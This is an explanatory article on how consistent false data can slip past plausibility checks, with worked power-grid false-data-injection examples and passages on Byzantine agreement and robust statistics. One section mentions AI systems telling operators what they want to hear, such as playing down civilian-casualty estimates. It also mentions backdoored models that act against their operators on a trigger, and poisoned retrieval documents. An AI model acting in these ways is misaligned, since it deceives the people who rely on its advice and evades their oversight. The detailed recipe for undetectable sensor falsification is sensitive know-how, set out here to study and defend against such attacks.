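# Can a decision-support system be misled by false data spread across a large, consistent dataset?

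## Decision-support systems and the checks on their input

A decision-support system is a computer system that turns data into estimates, forecasts, recommendations or plans that people or machines act on. Because bad data can lead to bad advice, the builders of these systems add checks that reject input figures which look wrong. Isaac Asimov's 1950 short story "The Evitable Conflict" gives a confident account of what such checks can do. In the story, four giant computers called the Machines run the world economy. Small things have begun to go wrong, and the World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, wonders whether somebody has fed the Machines false data.

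Hiram Mackenzie, the official in charge of the Northern Region, thinks it is nearly impossible to mislead the Machine with false data. He says people and devices screen the data beforehand, but he doesn't rely on this because people take bribes and devices break. He argues instead that a wrong datum is "one which is inconsistent with all other known data", and that neither people nor the Machine have any other criterion. For example, the Machine would give no answer if asked to plan Iowa's farming around an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit, because years of records make that figure nearly impossible.

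LitCharts' *I, Robot* study guide summarises this as the Machines recognising outliers, which omits an exception that Mackenzie grants. The Machine would accept false data that belonged to a self-consistent whole, if the whole was wrong in a way too subtle for the Machine to detect or outside its experience. He believes that no human could produce the first kind of error, and that the second is almost as hard to produce and gets harder as the Machine gains experience. Byerley accepts this, and the events turn out to have another explanation, so nobody in the story tests the exception. Mackenzie's confidence rests on the claims that false data can be recognised only by its disagreement with other data, and that nobody could make a false dataset large and coherent enough to show no disagreement.

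### What the systems take as given

Most decision-support systems do narrower jobs than Asimov's. Grid operators use them for power dispatch, which means deciding which power stations should run and at what output, based on meter readings and a demand forecast. Airlines use them to plan a flight's route and fuel load from the forecast winds, the aircraft's weight and the list of closed airspace. Shops use them to order stock.

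A shop's ordering software is a simple example of this dependence on input. Suppose the shop sells 50 units of a product a day, deliveries take four days, and the manager wants 100 units in reserve. The software aims for 4 × 50 + 100 = 300 units and orders the difference between 300 and the recorded stock. If the recorded stock is 280 but the shelf holds only 40, the software calculates correctly but orders 20 units instead of the 260 needed, and the shop sells out within a day.

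An automated planning system is a decision-support system that outputs a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built an influential early one, STRIPS, in 1971. A problem in its input language consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each with preconditions (what must hold before the action) and postconditions (what holds after it). The planner searches for a sequence in which each action's preconditions hold in the state left by the earlier actions. This search assumes that the starting state is described correctly. If the description puts a truck at the depot when it is actually in a ditch, the planner can return a plan that satisfies every rule but cannot be carried out.

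A person often has to approve a system's recommendation before it is carried out, but this protects against false data less than one might hope. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military uses by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical system that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An officer still authorises the strike, but chooses from the software's list and has little time to verify it independently. Catching false input therefore depends heavily on the checks that run before anyone sees a recommendation.

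### Four kinds of plausibility check

A plausibility check is any test that accepts or rejects data based on whether they look right. Official statisticians call this data validation and have documented their checks in unusual detail. The common ones fall into four groups.

Format and range checks can work on a single value. For example, a weight cannot be negative (van der Loo and de Jonge, *Data Validation*, 2020). An age must be a whole number, so a format check will catch the word "employed" in the age field.

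A historical check compares a new value with earlier values of the same quantity. *Validation levels* (Morente-Oria, 2025), a reference page for European statistical offices, gives the example of a figure that should not differ by more than 10% from the previous period's figure. Such limits are rules of thumb. Van der Loo and de Jonge remark that analysts may not expect an economic sector to grow by more than 5% in a quarter, but such growth would not break any law of nature.

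Outlier tests compare a value with its peers. If nine branches of a shop each report selling between 45 and 55 crates a day and a tenth reports 500, the tenth stands out. A simple test takes the median of the ten reports, measures how far a typical report lies from it, and flags any report many times further away. Both the median and the typical distance are calculated from the same batch of data as the value being tested. The term "outlier" is used loosely, and Morente-Oria also applies it to a jump from the previous period.

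Cross-checks use a known relation between different figures. The numbers of men and women in a population table must add up to the total, and a person with a job should be at least 15. The figures may also come from different reporters. A mirror check compares the exports that country A declares to country B with the imports that B declares from A, which should be equal. In other cases, the relation comes from a model. A flight-planning system can calculate how much fuel an aircraft of a given weight should burn in a given wind, and flag a reported consumption that is far from the result.

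The response to a failed check depends on the rule. Morente-Oria (2025), in *Definitions*, distinguishes hard edits, which data must satisfy for logical or mathematical reasons (no child is older than its parent), from soft edits, which flag merely suspicious values, such as one that seems very high compared with the historical record. Staff then either correct the values until they satisfy the rules or accept the values and revise the rules.

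### Fit with other data

Each of these checks measures how well data fit with other data, or with expectations that people formed from other data, not whether the data are true. The formal definition in van der Loo and de Jonge shows this. They treat a dataset as a collection of pairs, each made of a key (say, "age of person 1") and a value (say, 34). A validation function assigns True or False to every dataset that somebody could have observed. At least one possible dataset must pass and at least one must fail, since otherwise the function would check nothing. The function's only argument is the dataset, so a dataset that records person 1's age as 34 gets the same result whether the person is really 34 or 61.

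More demanding checks use more data. Van der Loo and de Jonge grade rules by the variety of information they need. They describe a data point as an attribute of a particular thing, of a certain type, at a certain moment, and a rule's level is the number of those four elements for which it needs more than one instance. A range check is at level zero, and the most complex rules are at level four. The scale in Morente-Oria has six levels. It starts with the file's format, then checks consistency within the dataset, with other datasets from the same source, with other sources in the same field, with other fields in the same organisation, and finally with the data of other organisations such as the World Bank. Someone who deliberately puts false data into the input (the falsifier) has more figures to keep consistent at each level, but even the highest level only compares one table with another.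 A few of the listed checks concern the sender instead, such as whether the authorised authority sent the file, but an authorised sender can still send false figures.

According to Morente-Oria, data that pass the checks may still be incorrect, but data that fail are certainly incorrect. The second claim is too strong for soft edits, since a sector that has never grown by more than 5% in a quarter may one day do so. Rules can also be faulty. Van der Loo and de Jonge give the example of a rule set in which one rule requires men to have incomes above 2,000 and another requires them to have incomes below 1,000, so no man's record can pass, however accurate. Mackenzie's Machine would likewise reject a 57-degree July in Iowa even if the figure were accurate.

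### Falsified, mistaken, out of date or invented

A consistency check is more likely to catch an honest error than a falsification by someone who knows the check. If a clerk mistypes the number of women in a town, the figures for women and men no longer add up to the recorded total, which reveals the error. Such a falsifier would change the total as well. Honest errors can also agree with one another when they share a cause, as when ten thermometers from one badly calibrated batch all read two degrees high. That agreement is accidental, because nobody adjusted the readings to pass a check.

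*Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments*, a scoping review of health records, distinguishes currency, correctness and plausibility. Data are current if staff entered them recently enough to represent the patient's state at the time in question. The review defines plausibility as the possibility that a value is true given other variables or the order of events. For instance, a patient's date of birth must precede the date of treatment. A list of medicines that was correct last year can pass every check of this kind and still be the wrong list to prescribe from now. Deliberately presenting old readings as current is falsification, even if every reading was once genuine.

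Checks on the input cannot help with errors that a system introduces after receiving it. A language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, may invent a reference or a figure that appears in none of the documents it was given. A system can also distort correct input. Among the failures that need no attacker, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list the tendency of AI systems to give operators the answer they want, for example by playing down an estimate of civilian casualties. Input checks become relevant only when one system's output becomes another system's input, because the first system's errors are then false input data like any other.

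### Where false data can enter

A falsifier has four places to work.

- **At the source.** The person or instrument that makes the record makes a false one: the shop manager enters 280 units where the shelf holds 40. Encryption and secure cables then deliver the false figure intact.
- **In transit.** The source is honest, but somebody changes the figure on its way to the system or sends a counterfeit that the receiver takes for the real thing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give spoofed sensor data as an example, with a misidentified target as the possible result.
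- **In training data.** Many newer systems learn their behaviour from examples, and an attacker who corrupts the examples can change what the system learns. The memo warns of subtly incorrect behaviour that is hard to detect afterwards, and of models that behave normally in tests and act against their operators only when a particular trigger appears. The live input may be entirely correct in such a case, so a check on live input has nothing to find.
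- **In documents consulted at the time of a question.** Some systems built on language models fetch documents when a user asks something and base the answer on them, a step known as retrieval. A false document in the collection, say a forged notice that a runway has reopened, can then shape the answer although the model and the question are both sound. Range checks and sums are of little use on a paragraph of prose.

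### Internal and external consistency

Internal consistency is the agreement of data with one another and with the system's model, while external consistency is their agreement with the facts they are meant to describe. If the shop's stock record, sales ledger and delivery notes all support the figure of 280, but someone counts 40 on the shelf, the data are internally consistent but not externally consistent.

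David Clark and David Wilson made this distinction a design rule in their 1987 integrity model. According to the summary in Katzke and Ruthberg's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989), the model requires somebody to verify that trusted data is consistent with the real world. *Commercial Security*, which discusses the model, points out that stock lists and ledgers describe physical goods and money, which staff can count.

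The shelf count bears on Mackenzie's claim that people and Machines have no criterion except agreement with known data. He could reply that the count is only one more datum, which is true in a sense, since the number 40 has to be typed in like any other. But the person who counted checked the goods rather than the records, so a falsifier who controls all the records does not thereby control the count.

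Many data, though, cannot be checked directly against what they describe. A demand forecast, for example, describes a day that has not happened yet. *Applying an Electronic Health Records Data Quality Framework Across Service Sectors*, a case study of juvenile justice records, observes that administrative records are typically the only documentation of what they contain. Ideally, an assessor would compare such records with an established standard of accuracy. Without one, the study follows an earlier proposal to judge the records by comparing entries within the same database, which tests internal consistency.

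## Why a consistent falsification passes a consistency check: the power grid

The control centre of a power grid can't observe the whole grid directly, so it relies on meter readings from power stations, substations and lines. A program called a state estimator uses the readings to estimate the grid's most likely condition and checks whether they agree with one another. Operators and other programs then use the estimate to dispatch power and to work out what would happen if a line or a generator failed. Both the check and a falsification that passes it can be written as equations, so the grid can be used to show exactly how Mackenzie's exception (false data that belong to a self-consistent whole) can arise.

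### From readings to an estimate

The simplest state estimators use a linear approximation called the DC model, although the grid carries alternating current. The voltage at each node rises and falls in a regular cycle, and the node's voltage angle measures how far it leads or lags a reference node in that cycle. Power flows from nodes that are ahead towards nodes that are behind. In the DC model, the flow along a line equals the difference between the angles at its two ends, divided by the line's reactance (a measure of how strongly the line opposes alternating current). An estimator that has found all the angles can therefore calculate every flow.

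Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, write the relation between m meter readings and n unknown angles as

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the list of angles and e is the list of meter errors. H is a matrix, a table of numbers with one row for each meter and one column for each angle. Its entries depend on how the lines connect the nodes and on each line's reactance. Grids usually have more meters than unknown angles, and the extra readings make a consistency check possible.

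An example grid has three nodes joined by three lines, each with a reactance of 1. Node 3 is the reference, so its angle is 0 and only the angles x1 and x2 at the other nodes are unknown. A meter on each line measures its flow. The flow is x1 − x2 from node 1 to node 2, x1 from node 1 to node 3, and x2 from node 2 to node 3, so the rows of H are (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the true state is (0.3, 0.1) and the meters are exact, the readings are (0.2, 0.3, 0.1). The first and third readings must add up to the second, because the angle difference between nodes 1 and 3 is the sum of the differences along the route through node 2.

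Real readings never balance perfectly, so the estimator looks for the angles that fit them best. It minimises the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings and the readings that the angles predict, and gives more weight to more accurate meters. The solution is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped, and W contains the weight of each meter, 1/σ², with σ being the meter's standard error.

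The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the difference between the readings and the values the best estimate predicts. To test the readings, the estimator divides each meter's residual by that meter's σ, squares the results and adds them up. If the meter errors are independent and normally distributed, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so the operator can work out how large ordinary meter errors are likely to make it. The operator picks an acceptable rate of false alarms and looks up the matching threshold. The three-node grid has one surplus reading, so its threshold at a false-alarm rate of 5% is 3.84.

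Suppose a falsifier adds 0.3 to the second reading. The readings become (0.2, 0.6, 0.1), which are out of balance by 0.3. The best-fitting estimate is (0.5, 0.2), which predicts readings of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), each 0.1 away from the actual reading. If the standard meter error is 0.01, each residual is ten times that error, and the test statistic is 3 × 10² = 300. The estimator raises an alarm, but the residuals don't show which meter is at fault because all three are equally large.

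### The change that leaves the residual alone

Liu, Ning and Reiter found a whole family of changes that never raise this alarm. The falsifier picks any list of errors c to introduce into the estimated angles, and adds Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The estimate has shifted by exactly c, but the residual is unchanged. If the unaltered readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

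In the three-node grid, a falsifier who wants to raise the estimate of x1 by 0.3 and leave that of x2 unchanged chooses c = (0.3, 0). Then Hc = (0.3, 0.3, 0), so the falsifier adds 0.3 to both the first and second readings. The readings become (0.5, 0.6, 0.1). The first and third still add up to the second, so the test statistic is 0, and the estimator reports x1 as 0.6, twice its true value. The same 0.3 error in the second reading alone produced a statistic of 300.

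The falsification passes the check because Hc is the change the readings would show if the grid's state had moved by c. The false readings equal H(x + c) + e, which is what untampered meters with the same errors would report from a grid in the state x + c. A more sophisticated formula applied to the same readings would not detect the falsification unless the operator also had some reason to think the state x + c unlikely.

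Engineers already had methods for dealing with several bad readings at once. The older ones discard the reading with the largest scaled residual and repeat the calculation until the test passes. This works for independent faults, but related faults can give an accurate reading the largest scaled residual, so later methods examine suspect readings in groups. According to Liu and colleagues, all of these methods still use the size of the residual to decide whether anything is wrong, so false data that doesn't increase the residual won't trigger a search for bad readings.

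Mohammad (2018), in *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid*, tried this on a simulated grid of five nodes and six lines. The chi-square test and a test of the largest scaled residual both caught random false readings but missed a change of the form Hc. He then chose c so that one line appeared congested. When he entered a matching demand pattern into a market simulation, an expensive generator had to start up, and the electricity price at four of the five nodes rose from $15 per megawatt-hour to between $22.57 and $32.88.

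### How many meters the falsifier needs

A falsifier who can change only some of the meters has less choice. Suppose the falsifier can change k of the m meters. The other m − k readings must stay as they are, so Hc must be zero at each of them, which gives m − k equations for the n unknown numbers in c. If there are fewer equations than unknowns, a nonzero solution always exists. Liu, Ning and Reiter state in the 2011 journal version of their 2009 paper, as a theorem, that an undetected attack always exists if k > m − n, that is, if the falsifier controls more meters than the grid has surplus readings. In the three-node grid, the falsifier needs two meters, and any two will do.

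That threshold is high in a large grid. The paper's simulations used the IEEE test systems, model grids that researchers share as benchmarks and name after their number of nodes, or "buses". The largest of these used, the 300-bus system, has 1,122 meters, so a falsifier must control a little over 820 of them, about 73%, before the theorem guarantees that an attack is possible. The threshold is this high because the guarantee has to hold even for the selection of meters least useful to a falsifier. Most selections are more useful, and a falsifier who can choose the meters needs very few.

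| | 118-bus system | 300-bus system |
|---|---|---|
| Meters in total | 490 | 1,122 |
| Share of randomly chosen meters with which an attack almost always exists | about 60% | about 40% |
| Meters needed to cause some undetected error, if the falsifier picks them | 4 | 4 |
| Meters needed to set one chosen angle and change no other | fewer than 35 | fewer than 40 |

The last row gives the worst case. Setting a typical angle took about 10 meters in every system tested, so around 10 of the 1,122 meters in the 300-bus system are usually enough to set one chosen angle. Setting ten chosen angles took between 55 and 140 meters.

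An attacker needs to falsify only a few readings because each node of a real grid connects to only a few others, so most entries of H are zero. Changing one angle affects only the readings on the adjoining lines and at the neighbouring nodes. For a node at the end of a single line, that means four readings: the flow at each end of the line and the power entering the grid at each of the two nodes. Finding such an attack in the 300-bus system took about a tenth of a second on an ordinary PC, so the calculation is not an obstacle.

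The falsifier's task gets much harder without a free choice of meters, for instance because some are behind a substation fence. When the falsifier controlled a random 30% of the meters, an undetected attack was possible about 60% of the time in the 300-bus system but only 10% of the time in the 118-bus system. Setting one angle without disturbing any other was harder still. With a random 700 of the 1,122 meters, the falsifier could do this for only 13 to 16 of the roughly 300 angles.

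A falsifier who controls too few meters to make a perfectly consistent change can still exploit the test's tolerance for honest errors. In the three-node grid, adding 0.03 to the second reading alone gives a statistic of 3, under the threshold of 3.84, and moves the estimate from (0.3, 0.1) to (0.32, 0.11). Liu and colleagues prove that the damage from such an attack, unlike that from a perfectly consistent one, has an upper limit. The limit depends on the unused tolerance and on the meters the falsifier controls.

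### What the falsifier has to know

All of this assumes that the falsifier knows H, which Liu and colleagues call a strong requirement. They reason that H changes often as equipment fails or goes out for maintenance, and that normally only staff at the power companies' control centres know the current configuration.

An out-of-date H gives the falsifier away. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, show with a similar three-node grid that the balance rule itself changes when a line opens or its reactance changes. Suppose that the reactance of the line between nodes 1 and 2 has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The same angle difference now drives twice the flow, so the rule becomes half the first reading plus the third equals the second. A falsifier who doesn't know this and adds 0.3 to the first two readings breaks the new rule by 0.15, and the test statistic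 rises to 100. (Some defences make such changes on purpose, or protect selected meters so that no consistent change is possible without them.)

The falsifier must also alter the readings, either at the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or on their way to the estimator. Even then, a wrong estimate may not cause harm. The 2009 paper warned of possible blackouts over large areas. The 2011 version is more cautious. It says that the harm depends on how the control centre uses the estimate, that experienced operators may notice something odd, and that the attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids".

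### The nonlinear model

The most important technical reservation concerns the DC model. Liu and colleagues concede that it becomes inaccurate in large grids. *Designing False Data Injection Attacks Penetrating AC-based Bad Data Detection System* (Tran, Pota and colleagues, 2020) reports that most simulated attacks use the DC model, whereas most industrial estimators use the full AC model. The AC model includes the size of the voltages as well as their angles, and its equations are nonlinear, so a function h(x) replaces Hx.

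A consistent falsification exists here too. Du, Pierrou and colleagues (2021) give the condition for it, established in earlier work, in *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters*. If the falsifier adds h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings, the residual again stays the same, provided that the estimator's step-by-step search settles on the false state x̂ + c, as it does in most practical cases. Because this expression contains x̂, the falsifier now needs to know the operator's current estimate as well as the grid.

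In a more accurate model of the three-node grid, each flow is the sine of the angle difference, so the amounts a falsifier must add to the readings depend on where x1 starts. Moving x1 from 0.3 to 0.6 requires adding 0.281 to the first reading and 0.269 to the second, while moving it from 0 to 0.3 requires 0.299 and 0.296. If the falsifier follows the linear recipe and adds 0.3 to both readings, the test statistic is about 0.6, which still passes. Adding 0.6 to both gives about 8, which fails. Du and colleagues write that an AC estimator easily detects attacks designed on the DC model, but how easily depends on the size of the change and the accuracy of the meters.

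For this reason, *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) describes the AC estimator as much harder to falsify. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) also counts the nonlinearity as an advantage for the operator, since a falsifier can hardly obtain the same estimate as the control centre. Falsification is still possible, though. In *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015) searched for the false data that would put the most power on a chosen line once the dispatch program had responded to the wrong estimate. They limited the size of the attack and how far the apparent demand could shift. In simulations on the AC model, the resulting attacks could overload lines with only moderate shifts in apparent demand.

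### Working with partial knowledge

Much of the later research is about how little a falsifier needs to know about the grid to avoid detection. Earlier work reviewed in *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) found that a more accurate model of the grid gives a falsifier a better chance of staying undetected.

A falsifier needs to know less about the grid if they falsify only part of it. If the states of the nodes on the edge of a region stay the same, the readings outside it still fit, and the falsifier needs to know only the properties of the lines inside. Du and colleagues estimate even those properties from small fluctuations in synchronised voltage and current readings. In simulations on a 39-bus system, their false data passed the residual test with very high probability, even when the change was large. The falsifier still has to read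 and alter measurements throughout the region.

Other researchers train neural networks on past readings to produce plausible false ones, but this method is not always reliable. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which only about 55% of the generated readings passed the residual test before further refinement. They also show that such readings can be detectable because they contain too little noise.

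*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) explains geometrically why the networks sometimes fail and why better ones can succeed. The sets of readings that a grid could physically produce form a surface within the much larger space of conceivable readings. In the linear three-node grid, this surface is the plane on which the first and third readings add up to the second. The residual measures only how far the actual readings lie from the surface. It doesn't depend on how the falsifier found a point on the surface, so exact knowledge of the grid is only one of several ways to find one.

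A network that reproduces every past reading may still leave the surface of consistent readings when it generates an altered one, because its training didn't constrain its output for altered readings. Xiao and Weng therefore build the general form of the power-flow equations into the network. These equations are ordinary physics and have the same form for every grid, so the network only has to learn the particular grid's parameters from past readings. They use this construction to argue that operators need defences other than checking whether measurements are consistent with each other.

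Many of these studies assume the falsifier has broad access to the meters. Islam and Takiddin (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid*, object that this assumption can exaggerate the effect of an attack, because a falsifier who can write to only some of the sensors must keep the altered readings consistent with the rest.

### Detecting small consistent changes

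Islam and Takiddin also describe a trade-off that should help the operator: larger false changes do more physical harm but are easier to notice. For example, a large false shift may pass the residual test and still look strange beside the last hour's readings. Li and colleagues studied a case that weakens this trade-off. Some changes of state barely affect the readings, so Hc is close to zero even though c is not. When they simulated an attack of this kind, the estimated states moved by more than 5% while the residual error stayed at about 0.00005.

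Their detector uses recent readings to learn which combinations of readings hardly vary in normal operation. One such combination in the three-node grid is the first reading plus the third minus the second, which always stays near zero. The detector then measures how far each new set of readings departs from the usual pattern and flags large departures. To prepare the data, Li and colleagues divide each complete set of readings by a single number and subtract the average set, which preserves relations such as "first plus third equals second". Rescaling each meter's readings separately, as analysts often do, would destroy these relations.

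They compared the new detector with four others on simulated grids of 14 to 118 buses, using load profiles from a utility in Pittsburgh. A general-purpose outlier detector missed the attack on every grid. Two neural networks that track readings over time did about as well as the new detector on the smallest grid, but on larger ones they struggled to locate the attack and raised false alarms after it had ended. A fourth detector, which tries to reconstruct the readings and flags those it reconstructs badly, did better on larger grids but missed the attack on the smallest. The new detector flagged the attack on every grid. It also worked with the AC model, though its results were less clear.

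The method worked when meter noise had a standard error of up to about 0.01 per unit (a hundredth of the grid's base value), which the authors consider typical of modern synchronised meters. Above that level, none of the detectors could reliably tell the attack from normal variation. On the 14-bus grid, noise of about 0.08 or more allowed a falsifier to shift the estimated state by 5% without being detected.

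The analysis also shows that a falsifier who has to estimate the grid's properties from noisy records will get them slightly wrong. Part of the false data then breaks the grid's physical relations, which the detector can exploit. This part is inversely proportional to the square root of the record's length, so four times as much data halves it. With an exact H, a = Hc and this part is zero, so the operator can recognise the attack only if the false state itself looks unusual.

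### Attacks on real grids

No attack of this kind on a real grid appears to be publicly documented. The results above come from proofs and simulations, and the real incidents that researchers cite as motivation were different. Xiao and Weng name Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked a uranium enrichment plant, and Triton, which attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant. Li and colleagues name the Ukrainian blackout of 2015, in which intruders opened circuit breakers by remote control, and two later intrusions into American energy networks. These cases show that outsiders can get into industrial control systems, which is one of the things a falsifier would need, but they don't show anyone calculating a consistent set of false readings to mislead a state estimator. The lack of a known case is weaker evidence that none has occurred than it would be for a cruder attack, because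 a successful attack of this kind would by design raise no alarm in the residual test. An overloaded line or an unexplained price would still leave something to investigate.

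## How many sources a falsifier must control

The falsified grid readings passed the residual test because a grid in a different state would have produced exactly the same readings without any falsification. The same argument applies to any dataset. Suppose a system could receive identical data in two situations, one where the data are genuine and one where they are falsified. Any test on the data gives the same result in both, so a test that raises an alarm when the data are falsified also raises a false alarm when they are genuine.

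Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, leads to the same conclusion. It multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the evidence. When both hypotheses predict the data equally well, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

An operator therefore needs something besides the data, such as prior knowledge that one of the two worlds is unlikely, or a limit on how many sources a falsifier could reach. Several fields have worked out how low that limit must be.

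### Recovering the truth from partly false readings

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) studies systems such as power grids and water networks. An operator has p sensors, and a falsifier controls at most q of them and can make them report any numbers. The operator knows how the system's state changes over time and how that state determines the honest sensors' readings, but not which sensors are false. The model is linear, the honest sensors have no random error, and the falsifier controls the same sensors throughout.

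If two states could each explain the readings with at most q false sensors, the operator can't always recover the true one. Suppose five thermometers in one tank read 20, 20, 20, 35 and 35 degrees. If at most two are false, the temperature must be 20, because 35 would require three false thermometers. If three may be false, both temperatures are possible. The operator of this tank needs fewer than half of the thermometers to be false, and Fawzi and colleagues show that no system can tolerate half or more of its sensors being false.

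Many systems tolerate far fewer, because a change in a system's state usually affects only some of its sensors. To be sure of correcting q false sensors, the operator needs every possible change of state to affect more than 2q sensors. If a change affects 2q sensors or fewer, the falsifier can set half of those sensors to the values they would show after the change and leave the others alone. The readings then fit both the old state with one half false and the new state with the other half false.

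In the three-node grid, the smallest number of meters that a change of state affects is two. Raising x1 alone changes the first and second readings, for example. Since 2 is not greater than 2 × 1, the operator can't be sure of correcting even one false meter. The readings (0.2, 0.6, 0.1), which broke the rule that the first and third must add up to the second, have three equally good explanations:

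| False meter | What honest meters would have read | Angles x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0.5, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.6 and 0.1 |
| Second | (0.2, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.3 and 0.1 |
| Third | (0.2, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 and 0.4 |

Detection is easier than correction because a falsifier avoids detection only by imitating a complete change of state, which takes two meters here.

A large grid can be nearly as vulnerable in the worst case. In the 300-bus system, falsifying four well-chosen meters is enough to make an undetected change. An operator with one set of readings from that grid can therefore be sure of correcting at most one false meter, because two false meters in the wrong places allow two equally good explanations of the readings.

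Watching the system over time can help, because a change that affects few sensors now may affect others later. Fawzi and colleagues prove that for almost all linear systems, enough successive readings raise the number of falsified sensors that can be corrected to the maximum, just under half of all sensors. "Almost all" here means that a system with randomly chosen coefficients would practically never be an exception. Real networks have many coefficients that are exactly zero, so they may well be exceptions. If the state doesn't change, repeated readings add nothing.

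Even where correction is possible, it can be slow. The best method finds the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings, and no known algorithm does this quickly for every large system. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the errors instead, but it may correct fewer false sensors.

### Sources that give different recipients different values

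These bounds assume that one operator sees all the readings. In a system spread over several computers, a false source can also send different values to different computers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem for generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be his order.

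Three generals can't solve this problem if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives an order to attack, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He must obey the order he received, because the commander may be loyal. Lieutenant 2 must obey his own order for the same reason. If the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

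With four generals, each lieutenant can tell the other two what order he received, then follow the majority of the three versions he has. A single lying lieutenant is outvoted. If the commander is the traitor, he can send three different orders, but all three lieutenants compare the same three versions and reach the same decision. In general, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so more than two-thirds must be loyal.

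Lamport and colleagues show that this threshold disappears if the generals can sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge, so the problem can be solved for any number of traitors. If a commander signs both an order to attack and an order to retreat, the lieutenants can compare the orders and see that he is a traitor.

Agreement doesn't make the agreed value true, however. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method guarantees only that all the computers use the same input. If one radar reports an aircraft that isn't there, four honest computers can all agree on the false report. The researchers recommend several separate input devices for important data, but that protection depends on how many of the devices the falsifier controls.

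### Small changes across many records

In a large dataset, a falsifier can divide a falsehood into parts too small to notice. Suppose 1,000 shops each report their weekly sales. True sales are 100 crates per shop, and each report has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 crates. A falsifier who wants to add 2,000 crates to the total could put them all into one report, which would then be 400 standard deviations too high. Dividing them among 100 reports would make each one 4 standard deviations too high, which many outlier tests would still detect. Dividing them among all 1,000 reports would add 2 crates to each, or only 0.4 standard deviations.

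An outlier test then reveals almost nothing. A test that flags reports more than three standard deviations from the median flags about three of the 1,000 in an honest batch, and about three in the false batch too, because the median has risen along with the reports. The average does reveal the error if the correct average is known. Random errors largely cancel out over 1,000 reports, so the average has a standard error of only 5% ÷ √1,000, or 0.158%. An error of 2% is 12.6 times that.

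The reports don't contain the correct average, so detecting the error requires an outside reference for the total, such as warehouse records showing that only 100,000 crates were delivered when the shops claim to have sold 102,000. The reference must also be accurate enough to distinguish the error from chance. If its standard error is 1%, the discrepancy is only about two standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large roughly one time in twenty.

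The falsifier doesn't have to control all 1,000 shops. Robust statistics, a field Peter Huber helped found in the 1960s, studies estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong. An ordinary average isn't robust, because one shop that reports an extra million crates raises it by 1,000. A median resists such a report, but every method has a limit. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) considers a falsifier who inspects all the records and replaces a share ε of them (less than half) with anything. With enough records, the best possible estimate of the average still has an error of order ε.

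More records don't remove this error, because the falsifier can make the batch look like an honest one with a different average. Suppose the shops' reports follow a normal distribution around 100 crates. The distribution for an honest batch averaging 102 overlaps this one by about 84%. The falsifier can make the batch look like an honest one averaging 102 by replacing the other 16% of the reports, mostly low ones, with suitable high ones. The falsifier would need the same share of a million reports. With only 5% of the reports, the falsifier could raise the average by about 0.6 crates. The average of a million honest reports would have a standard error of 0.005 crates, so the false average would be off by about 125 standard errors.

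This calculation assumes that the falsifier chooses which reports to replace after seeing all of them. Someone who controls a random 16% of the shops can't remove the low reports from the others, and would leave a slightly misshapen distribution that a large enough sample might reveal. (In some attacks on language models' training data, the number of false documents matters more than their share.)

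Records with many fields used to give the falsifier a further advantage, because small errors in each field can add up to a large error in the whole record. For example, equal errors in 100 fields combine, by Pythagoras' theorem, into an error ten times as large as the error in one field. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) developed the first efficient methods whose error doesn't grow with the number of fields for several common types of distribution. In many cases, the error is nearly proportional to the false share, ε. These methods remove the falsifier's extra advantage, but not the basic error of order ε.

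### How much agreement proves

Suppose five drivers report that a bridge is closed, and each is three times as likely to report this if the bridge is closed as if it is open. If they report independently, their combined evidence favours closure by 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1. If four of them merely repeat the first, the five reports together favour closure by only 3 to 1. The reports may be worded the same in both cases.

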